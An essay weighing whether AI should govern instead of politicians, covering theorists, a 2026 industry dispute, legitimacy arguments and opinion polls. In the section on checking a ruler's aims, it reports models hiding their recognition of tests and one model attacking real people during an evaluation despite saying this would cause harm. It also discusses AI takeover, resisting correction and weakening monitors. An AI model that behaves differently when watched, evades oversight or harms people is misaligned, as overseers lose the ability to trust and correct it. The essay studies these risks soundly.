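# Would humanity be better governed by AI than by human politicians?

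## What rule by AI would mean, and who has proposed it

Artificial intelligence (AI) would rule a country if a computer system, instead of elected people, made the binding political decisions, such as what to tax, whom to let in, and when to go to war. Debating societies argue the motion "This House would be governed by AI". The idea appeals because politicians tire, want money and glory, and vote on many things they know little about. In *Could AI replace politicians?*, Lechterman (2025) granted that chatbots lack most of these weaknesses but pointed out that they make things up, absorb prejudice from the text they learn from, and often reason in ways nobody can follow.

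People who argue about the motion often have different arrangements in mind. Suppose a country has to decide what to do about carbon emissions. AI might only advise, forecasting what a carbon tax would do to prices while the legislature votes as it pleases. Or people might choose the goal and let AI choose the means. For example, the legislature could vote to halve emissions in ten years, and an AI could set a legally binding tax rate each month. AI might also represent each citizen through a software agent that learns that person's opinions and votes in their place, as the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed. Only a ruling AI would also decide whether to cut emissions at all, how much growth to give up to do so, and who should bear the cost. Read strictly, the motion is about this last arrangement.

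Technocracy is rule by technical experts. In the version that the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra defends, citizens or politicians choose the goals and the experts choose the means, so an AI technocrat would set the tax rate but not decide what the tax should achieve. Epistocracy is rule by those who know most about politics, and many arguments for AI rule are epistocratic arguments that replace the educated voter with a machine. Algocracy, the philosopher John Danaher's term, is broader than AI rule. It covers any system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions, even if human officials remain in office. Legitimacy is the property that gives a government the right to make binding decisions. Competence alone does not give it that right, just as a stranger who would manage a family's money better than the family does has no right to the money. Alignment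 means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend.

### A temporary guardian

Few writers, as Lechterman observed, have argued outright for a total handover of political power. Those who came closest were more worried about dangerous technology than about bad politicians. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would take charge of the planet for a limited time. It would delay the Singularity, a point at which technology advances so fast that nobody can foresee the result, while people worked out how to go through it safely.

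Goertzel's AI would be about as much smarter than people as people are than apes, a gap he counted as mild. It would watch the world through online and offline surveillance, and control a large force of robots, along with factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its makers would give it the goals of ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and of blocking any technology that threatened its work. They would also give it strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

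Goertzel's argument has five premises. Four are claims of fact: nobody can practically halt technical progress; progress lets ever smaller and less skilled groups do ever greater damage; people are growing less able to monitor it; and a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement, that permanently stopping new technology would be bad. Even if all five are true, they support closer monitoring of dangerous technology but do not show that the monitor must also rule. An international inspectorate assisted by AI would address much the same worry while people kept the decisions. Goertzel passed over regulators as slow and unsophisticated, which was fair in 2011 but does not account for regulators who have good AI of their own.

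A more serious difficulty is that the Nanny's makers must get its aims right before they switch it on. Any goal that can be written down is vague enough to be read in ways nobody meant, and the strong inhibition against changing goals that is meant to keep a good Nanny good would also make a faulty one resist correction. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He proposed a further goal, to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that the Nanny has misread its instructions, but conceded that it might misread that one too. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch.

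So the Nanny at best makes the alignment problem smaller, by requiring a machine that stays as it is instead of one that improves itself without limit. Its planned end is also not quite fixed. Goertzel suggested that people might launch the Nanny again if 200 years was not enough, and the abstract of a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. Goertzel disliked the idea, compared it to government as something offensive but necessary, and asked readers to think about it, not to start building.

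### One ruler for the world, and whose wishes it would serve

The Nanny would be an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton need not be a machine. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. An AI that governed only Portugal would not be a singleton, because the definition requires control at the world level.

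The concept is descriptive, and Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, but this was a forecast, not a recommendation. A good singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. But a singleton would also remove every outside correction. When a single state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. The risk of AI rule therefore depends partly on its scope. Other countries could watch the results of AI rule in one country, but if AI ruled the whole world, there would be no other system to compare it with.

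Goertzel left the Nanny's goals to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, tried to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) because he thought programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity would want under better conditions for thinking. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but frustrate his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

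Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone and carries it much further. The machine works out what people would want if they

- knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- thought faster, and so saw the arguments and the simpler plans that they now miss;
- were more the people they wish they were, so that a man who wants to kill out of hatred, but holds that hatred never justifies killing, does not get help with the murder;
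- had grown up farther together, since people form their wishes in company and not in a padded cell.

It then looks for wishes that agree, counting their strength and clarity as well as how many people hold them, so a firm wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Finally, the extrapolated people judge the procedure itself, decide which of their desires it should have counted, and may rewrite or replace it.

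In the paper, Yudkowsky recommends only a starting procedure. He also described a society it might produce, with a few background rules that anyone could learn, but he wanted none of this built in. He declared the essay obsolete within two days because the first draft had confused the procedure with its possible result. He maintained that CEV never turns humanity's destiny over to "an external god", and that it would give way to direct voting as people became wise enough. Until then, a machine would act on a prediction of what people want, possibly against what they say they want. Yudkowsky saw the danger when humans do the predicting. He argued that if a hypothetical Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's answer should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. The case for CEV depends on a machine predicting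 so much better than humans that this rule no longer applies.

If people's extrapolated wishes do not agree, the 2004 paper says the machine must not guess. It should leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut down in a way that everyone can see. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is less strict. It says the machine should act where wishes agree and stay out where they do not, so it would protect people from extermination, which nearly everyone would want, but would not settle which pizza toppings are best. If wishes agreed on nothing, the designers should suspect their method. This is sensible advice for a superintelligence but not very helpful as a theory of government. People also disagree about tax rates and borders, but a state has to have some tax rate, and keeping the present one is also a choice.

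Agreement among people's extrapolated wishes could be worse than disagreement. Arbital describes a world in which 90% of people, even fully informed, would want the right to own artificial beings and hurt them. The suggested remedy is to extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and give them a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they voted no, the system would fall back on a filtered version, and if that failed too, it would shut down. This may be the best option available, but it gives the builders a veto, and Yudkowsky had designed CEV to give them no special privilege.

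Yudkowsky's confidence has fallen since. On the Arbital page, CEV is a target for a second AI at the earliest, after people have gained experience with a more limited machine that performs set tasks. In a 2023 note, he accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine wishes, in which people bargain under the threat that a random person becomes dictator. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the threatened outcome is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the other 99%. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. He adds that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt in any case.

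### Could a central machine know enough?

Even an AI with excellent aims would need to know what is happening in the society it governs. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, published by the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1945, is probably the best known argument that no central authority can have this knowledge. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details, but prices reflect them without anyone having to collect them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise on tin without needing to hear about the mine.

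The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers had solved the problem. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he proposed putting the economy's equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age. But he acknowledged that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

Hayek and Lange were partly arguing about different problems, which can be separated in the simplest kind of plan, a linear program. Let x be the list of quantities to produce, A the inputs that each product takes, b the available labour and materials, and c the value of one unit of each product. The planner looks for the x that makes c·x as large as possible while Ax ≤ b and no quantity is negative. Finding x requires computation, filling in A and b requires gathering local knowledge, and choosing c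 requires deciding what the plan is for.

Computing is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and households want 100 tonnes of steel. That steel needs 50 tonnes of coal, which needs 5 more tonnes of steel, which needs 2.5 more of coal, and so on in shrinking rounds until the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. With n goods, the textbook way to solve all the equations at once takes roughly n³ steps. Working in rounds takes far fewer, because most goods use only a small number of others directly. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell built their case for computer planning, *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), partly on this fact. At a billion steps a second, with 100 direct inputs for each good and 20 rounds, the times are these:

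| Number of goods | All at once (n³ steps) | In rounds (2,000 × n steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.002 seconds |
| 100,000 | about 12 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | about 32,000 years | 20 seconds |

Finding the best plan takes more work than finding a consistent one, but in practice it can also be done quickly. The usual tool for linear programs is the simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented for the US Air Force nearly 80 years ago. Planners still use it widely for supply chains, and the mathematician Sophie Huiberts said of it, in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), that "nobody's seen it not be fast". But speed helps only with computing the plan, which will still be wrong if the figures are wrong.

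There is less evidence on gathering local knowledge. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile built Cybersyn, a system designed by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer. State factories sent a few production figures to Santiago by telex, and a program checked them for unusual changes. A factory had some time to fix a problem before the alert went to the level above. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. The coup of September 1973 ended the project, much too early to judge it as a way of running an economy. In any case, Cybersyn partly followed Hayek's argument, because it left most decisions to the people on the spot.

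Cockshott and Cottrell replied to Hayek that firms already keep much of their supposedly local knowledge in computers, from which a planner could read it. This is truer now than when they wrote it. But their argument does not cover knowledge that nobody has recorded, or figures that people have reason to falsify, as Soviet managers did when they hid capacity to get easier targets. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted a computer to plan the economy, but they left the large choices, such as how much of the national income should go to public services, to popular vote.

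The historian Yuval Noah Harari extended the argument from economies to governments. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he argued that democracies did better than dictatorships in the twentieth century partly because they spread information and decisions among many people when nobody could process it all in one place. AI can, and it learns better with more data, so the concentration of information that used to hold dictatorships back may become their advantage. Three political scientists, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, replied in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that people who fear their government hide what they think, and officials pass flattering figures upward. An algorithm trained on such data repeats the regime's mistakes while appearing precise, and the regime has no free press or elections it could lose to expose them. This seems right, but the problem doesn't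 depend on fear. Even a well-meaning AI ruler would get bad data once people learned which answers lowered their taxes.

### The dispute of November 2026

For most of its history, this debate was confined to academics and futurists, but people at the companies that build AI are now having it too. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. Supporters of this view draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that once the figures show the car drives more safely than a person, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that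 nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, also defended human agency.

The comparison with self-driving cars supports less than the people who use it want, because the passengers choose the destination and the AI chooses only how to get there. Most of the remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Mills collected also mainly concern AI choosing the means, such as one from February about turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. One remark, from a 2024 essay, goes further and imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, but Amodei offered this as one possible future and said that the distribution could derive from human values. He has said elsewhere that there will be many cases in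 which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quoted him in Newsweek as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will, and as insisting that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He thought the report had confused AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he has mixed views on automating tasks. He thinks more automation would save lives in many cases, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The distinction between governing and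 doing tasks is sound, but it would be hard to maintain if people lost their influence one task at a time, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its report, which had covered Anthropic's response at length. Amodei had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he argued for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

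## Arguments over legitimacy and control

### A box that decides well

An AI technocracy, in which people set the goals, falls between AI that completes tasks and AI that governs. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) argues for it from three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that the society should carry out the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra did not think AI was good enough yet, and told readers to treat the paper as void until it was.

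To keep technical doubts out of the way, he imagined a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that it makes much better policy than human experts do, and have turned up no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. If the society should still refuse to use the box, the reason cannot be that it decides badly. Sætra considered five other reasons:

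- **People need political activity to live well**, on one reading of Aristotle. Sætra replied that few citizens are active now, and that a politics confined to basic values would be easier to join.
- **People will not accept a government they have no part in.** He replied that everyone would be equally free to debate the goals and equally excluded from the details. He also cited WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results fairer.
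- **Machines cannot make moral decisions.** Taken strictly, this would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assist. Sætra added that a machine with no morals has none to corrupt.
- **Nobody can follow the machine's reasons.** Politicians cannot follow all their economists' reasons either, he replied, and can judge both by results.
- **Nobody answers for the machine's mistakes.** The law could hold its makers responsible, or a human council could supervise it.

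These replies depend on people controlling the goals, but goals are hard to separate from means. Suppose voters ask for prosperity and equality. One tax plan would raise average income by 3% and a measure of inequality by two points, while another would raise income by 1% and leave inequality unchanged. The first plan is better only if a point of inequality matters less than 1% of income. Unless voters have decided how to weigh the two, the machine will decide for them, and voters who decided every such question would be back to ordinary politics. Sætra acknowledged that technical questions are also political, but his scheme requires a clearer division between goals and means than is possible in most budgets.

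Sætra also required backup systems and human intervention in a crisis, because the Covid-19 pandemic had disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. With these conditions, the paper supports less than full AI rule. Few academics have defended even this limited role for AI. Sætra later co-wrote a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh, that warned against diluting democracy by algorithms.

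### Decisions that nobody can follow

Sætra framed the objection about participation as a prediction of what people will accept, which polls can test. Whether a government has the right to rule is a different question. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy about it. Danaher is an exception. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about epistocracy.

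Estlund showed that judging governments by their results can commit people to rule by the few. In any society, some people will know better than others which political outcomes are best. If legitimacy depends on reaching those outcomes, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when these people have most or all of the power. Estlund rejected this conclusion because a government must justify itself with reasons that the people it governs can understand and accept, and superior knowledge does not guarantee such reasons. Danaher noticed that the argument applies equally well to a machine that knows better about one kind of decision, since it does not require a permanent educated class.

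He separated two complaints about such machines. One is hiddenness: they collect and use people's data without consent, which is a matter of privacy. The other is opacity, which can remain even if nothing is secret. His example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to put books with books and DVDs with DVDs. Under "chaotic storage", an algorithm sends each item to whichever shelf has room, and when an order comes in, it plots the worker's route. Everyone understands the purpose, which is efficiency, but no worker could find anything without the machine. Danaher feared that public decisions would go the same way, as governments adopted one system after another for good reasons until nobody could follow the whole. His argument runs:

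1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

The first premise comes from a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures count. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. Knowing a system's purpose is not enough either, because a taxpayer who learns only that the software picks out likely evaders cannot challenge the factors it used. Danaher supported the second premise by pointing out that companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, that machine learning produces rules its programmers often cannot explain, and that algorithms run on top of one another, so people would have to understand more than one.

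He did not conclude that governments should scrap these systems. Without them, an understaffed tax office would catch fewer evaders, and officials would go back to relying on their own judgement, prejudices included. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities from such prejudice, although Danaher noted that programmers can also build it in. He therefore looked for ways to keep the benefits without losing public understanding, and found problems with all four that he considered:

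- Human review, which European law already required in some cases, fails if no reviewer can understand the system. If only experts can, power passes to them, which brings back epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants that improve thinking might help citizens catch up with experts, but not with software that sifts billions of pieces of data.
- Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but a recording does not explain an algorithm.
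- A personal AI assistant could explain other algorithms, but someone else would have to build it, and its user might simply defer to it. In the chess teams of the time that paired a human with a computer, top players were at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often.

Danaher thought some combination of review and enhancement might work, but doubted that it would arrive in time. Among the proposed remedies, AI assistants have advanced the most since then. A chatbot can now explain a tax law in plain words to anyone who asks, but users still have to trust the explanation and the company behind it.

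Danaher expressly set aside the case of machines that seize control of government and serve their own interests. Such a coup would be illegitimate even if the machines explained every decision clearly. His argument applies to a handover that people choose because AI decides better, where it depends only on the part of the first premise about participation. An AI ruler might publish short, clear laws that everyone understood, but citizens would still have no part in making them. On the mixed view, this loss has to be weighed against better results, so the argument gives a reason against AI rule but doesn't show that good government could never outweigh it.

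### Whether politicians would pass

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replied that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' duties to the public, but is not wrong in itself. For example, a tax office that hides its reasons leaves the taxpayer no way to appeal. Volkov argued that rulers' duties do not seem to bind an algorithm in the relevant sense, so the standards for human government apply less strongly to it, and opponents of algocracy need a new basis for their view.

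The point about opacity seems right, but the point about duties supports AI rule less than it appears to. Officials who use an algorithm owe the public an explanation of what it does. Under full AI rule, there might be nobody who owed that explanation, and citizens could reasonably object to that.

Human politicians would also do badly on Danaher's test. Cabinets meet in private, parties trade votes, and few legislators read a finance bill in full. Danaher answered that deference to experts is a compromise people should overcome if they can, not a standard to preserve. Sætra needed only to show that AI would be no worse than the present system in this respect and better in others. On opacity alone, Sætra has the stronger argument. But voters who cannot follow a finance bill can still dismiss the government that passed it, and that power would be harder to reproduce with a machine in charge.

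### A kind master

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) makes this lack of control its main objection. It takes its idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave is therefore dominated even if the master never gives an order. Democratic laws also interfere with people, but they need not dominate them, because citizens can contest the laws and remove those who make them.

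Sparrow then supposed that researchers build a superintelligence that cares about people. He argued that it would treat people as a kind owner treats a pet, and that they would be free only for as long as it chose. He considered having the AI serve as an executive that carries out what people decide, and granted that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he held that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to arguments, and it must lose power if citizens remain unconvinced, in the last resort because they can overthrow it. A superintelligence could prevent them from overthrowing it.

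A promise that the machine will never want to harm people does not answer the objection either, because it still could if it wanted to. Its makers would have to make it impossible for the machine to want that. Sparrow doubted that they could, and warned that fixed aims would be dangerous if they were slightly wrong, a problem Goertzel's Nanny shared. Sparrow also borrowed Pettit's practical test that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People at a machine's mercy would try to please it, as employees do with a boss who can make trouble for them on a whim.

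This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks freedom only means being left alone, since a benevolent AI might leave people alone more than most governments do. Sparrow also said there might be circumstances in which people should accept life as an AI's pets.

His objection does not apply to every AI in office. Suppose a parliament appointed an AI for five years, kept control of the army and the power supply, and could dismiss the AI by a simple majority. If the parliament could dismiss it in practice, the AI would dominate nobody, but it would not rule in the strict sense, because the parliament would hold the highest power. An AI that held the highest power itself would dominate people however well it treated them.

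### A state that no longer needs its people

A parliament's right to dismiss an AI means little if people can no longer enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose that ability without a coup, a sudden advance in AI or any machine that seeks power.

One argument is that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to function. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and managers will lose business to firms that do not. Workers will then earn less, spend less and gain little by striking. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits will have little reason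 to represent its citizens. The same reasoning applies to soldiers. Governments have fallen because troops refused to fire on a crowd, and a government with obedient machines would not face that risk.

Each loss of human control makes the next more likely, because companies that grow rich from AI can use that money to influence laws and public opinion, and so grow richer. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer affect what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to meet basic needs.

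States funded by oil offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide a lot for their citizens but give them little say, much as in the milder outcome. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so revenue that does not come from citizens' work need not end democracy. But Norway also taxes its citizens' work, and a fully automated state might not need to.

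The main reply is that people would notice they were losing power and act together to stop it. They could tax AI profits and share out the money, or reserve certain offices for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would need political power to protect their economic position, but their economic losses would be weakening that power. This explains why late resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that people would fail to act early, while governments still need their work.

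An AI government would not need its citizens' work from the start, so it might neglect them. An elected government could also neglect people once it stopped needing them, so keeping human politicians is not sufficient protection. A ruling AI with the right aims might keep serving people it did not need, but it is difficult to know beforehand whether its aims are right.

### Checking a ruler's aims

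*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems will always behave as intended. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "Alignment is not solved". Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In AISI's tests of models before their release, many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

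Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could look harmless during the test and behave differently in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

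Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they know they are being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The 43% figure makes good test results harder to trust, but without a fuller estimate it does not show that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real.

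People cannot safely rely on a model's stated reasons either. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An AI ruler might therefore satisfy Danaher's demand for reasons by explaining every decision, yet people might learn little from those explanations about why it acted.

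Voters cannot reliably check politicians' aims either, and candidates know that people are watching. Researchers can at least examine a model's internal workings and repeat a test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a candidate. But a politician who turns out to have deceived everyone still faces courts, rivals and the next election, while an AI with supreme power might face none of these. Sætra's box had passed rigorous tests before anyone proposed to obey it, but the most important test of a real AI is how it behaves once nobody can remove it. The only sure way to run that test is to give the AI that much power.

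## What people say in polls and experiments, and how they vote

Nobody has tested whether AI would govern better than politicians, but pollsters have asked people whether they would want to try it. The answers measure only perceived legitimacy, or whether people think a government has the right to rule. Reported support for letting AI decide ranges from under 4% in one international survey to 75% among Chinese respondents in another, partly because pollsters asked very different questions.

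### How the question changes the answer

The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain, which polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reported that a quarter of them would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. In the university's own report, 25% were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, which someone could support while still wanting to keep the politicians.

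Two years later, support seemed to have doubled. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) reported that 51% of 2,769 Europeans backed the university's new proposal. Support reached 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, while 69% of respondents in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed it. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it and 60% of Americans opposed it. These differences are hard to interpret, partly because Chinese citizens do not directly elect their national legislature and so would give up less than British voters would.

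The proposal was also much smaller than the headline suggested. The pollsters had asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, which could be outvoted if it held a minority of the seats. König (2023) pointed out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that people who just wanted a smaller parliament could also say yes. The two polls asked different questions in partly different countries, so they do not show that support doubled.

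König's own survey suggests that the wording mattered a lot. He asked 1,115 people from a German online panel to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale, from routine office work to making decisions for politicians and standing in elections. Support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine office work scored above the midpoint on average. About 10% of respondents gave the most far-reaching uses a score of three or more, whereas about 45% of Germans had accepted IE University's proposal. The scales differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

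An American poll used a question closer to the motion. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, asked 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 about taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports that 41% were in favour, 49% were against and 10% were unsure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 35% of all respondents strongly against and 21% strongly in favour.

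Nobody over 39 took part, so the poll doesn't represent American voters as a whole. Some of its other questions are also less informative than they look. For example, 35% would let an AI control the world's largest militaries, but respondents were told the purpose was to reduce deaths in war, which gave them a reason to agree. Respondents could also interpret "an advanced AI system" however they liked, including as a machine that never makes mistakes.

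People are much warier of AI when the decision is about a particular person. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about using AI to decide parole, loans, hiring, university places and who should get a medical procedure first. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and roughly half (45% to 54%) wanted it kept out entirely. The online sample was weighted to match the population but not drawn at random, and it covered all ages, so the results may not reflect the views of the young voters Rasmussen polled. Still, it would be strange to trust AI with most of a country's laws but not with a car loan, so some of the young voters who told Rasmussen they would hand over power had probably not thought about what the AI would decide.

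Opinions about AI are also unsettled. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers found that by August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, although overall confidence had hardly moved from 46%. The presidency had changed hands in the meantime, and many people were probably judging the politicians and companies associated with AI rather than how well it would govern.

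Heartland's Donald Kendal attributed the support for AI to disillusionment with broken institutions, and IE University explained its 2019 result in much the same way. This is plausible, but König found little evidence for it in Germany, where political discontent explained almost nothing once he accounted for people's other views. People who valued pluralism and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to let AI replace politicians, and so were people with populist views. Those who were more willing tended to think that politics should simply give people what they want, or that citizens should leave politicians to get on with the job. People who favoured rule by experts were no keener on AI than anyone else, which casts some doubt on the idea that AI rule is another form of technocracy. However, König's data come from one country and predate ChatGPT.

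### Judging AI better without wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, put several versions of the question in its 2026 work. The ninth round of its Global Dialogues had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. They came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and 67% were under 35, so they do not represent their countries or the world. The project reported these answers:

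| Statement or choice | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| They would most like an AI to decide community matters on their behalf | 3.7% |
| They would most like a human to decide on their behalf | 8.4% |
| They would most like to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues | 49.7% |
| Common ground found by AI should be the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
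| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |

The first figure, 36.6%, may not come from the same survey round as the others. The Collective Intelligence Project's article draws on the ninth round, but it gives no sample size for this figure, though it does for many of its other results, and the figure is very close to those from the year before. The project's report on 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*, puts agreement at 37%. A little over a third is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the same people may not have answered both questions, so the figures don't show that nine in ten of those who agreed then refused to let AI decide.

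The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review from the same year, gives a much higher figure, saying that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That number almost certainly comes from a different question, about trust in chatbots. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* lists the results of the fourth round: 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, also gives separate figures of 37% for better decisions and 56.6% for trust in chatbots.

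In the Collective Intelligence Project's report on 2025, 58% of people trusted chatbots and 28% trusted their representatives. At least 30% must therefore have trusted chatbots but not their representatives. The two totals alone don't show how many people trusted one more than the other, so they don't support the report's claim that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives. Only about 34% trusted AI companies, one of which would presumably have to build an AI ruler.

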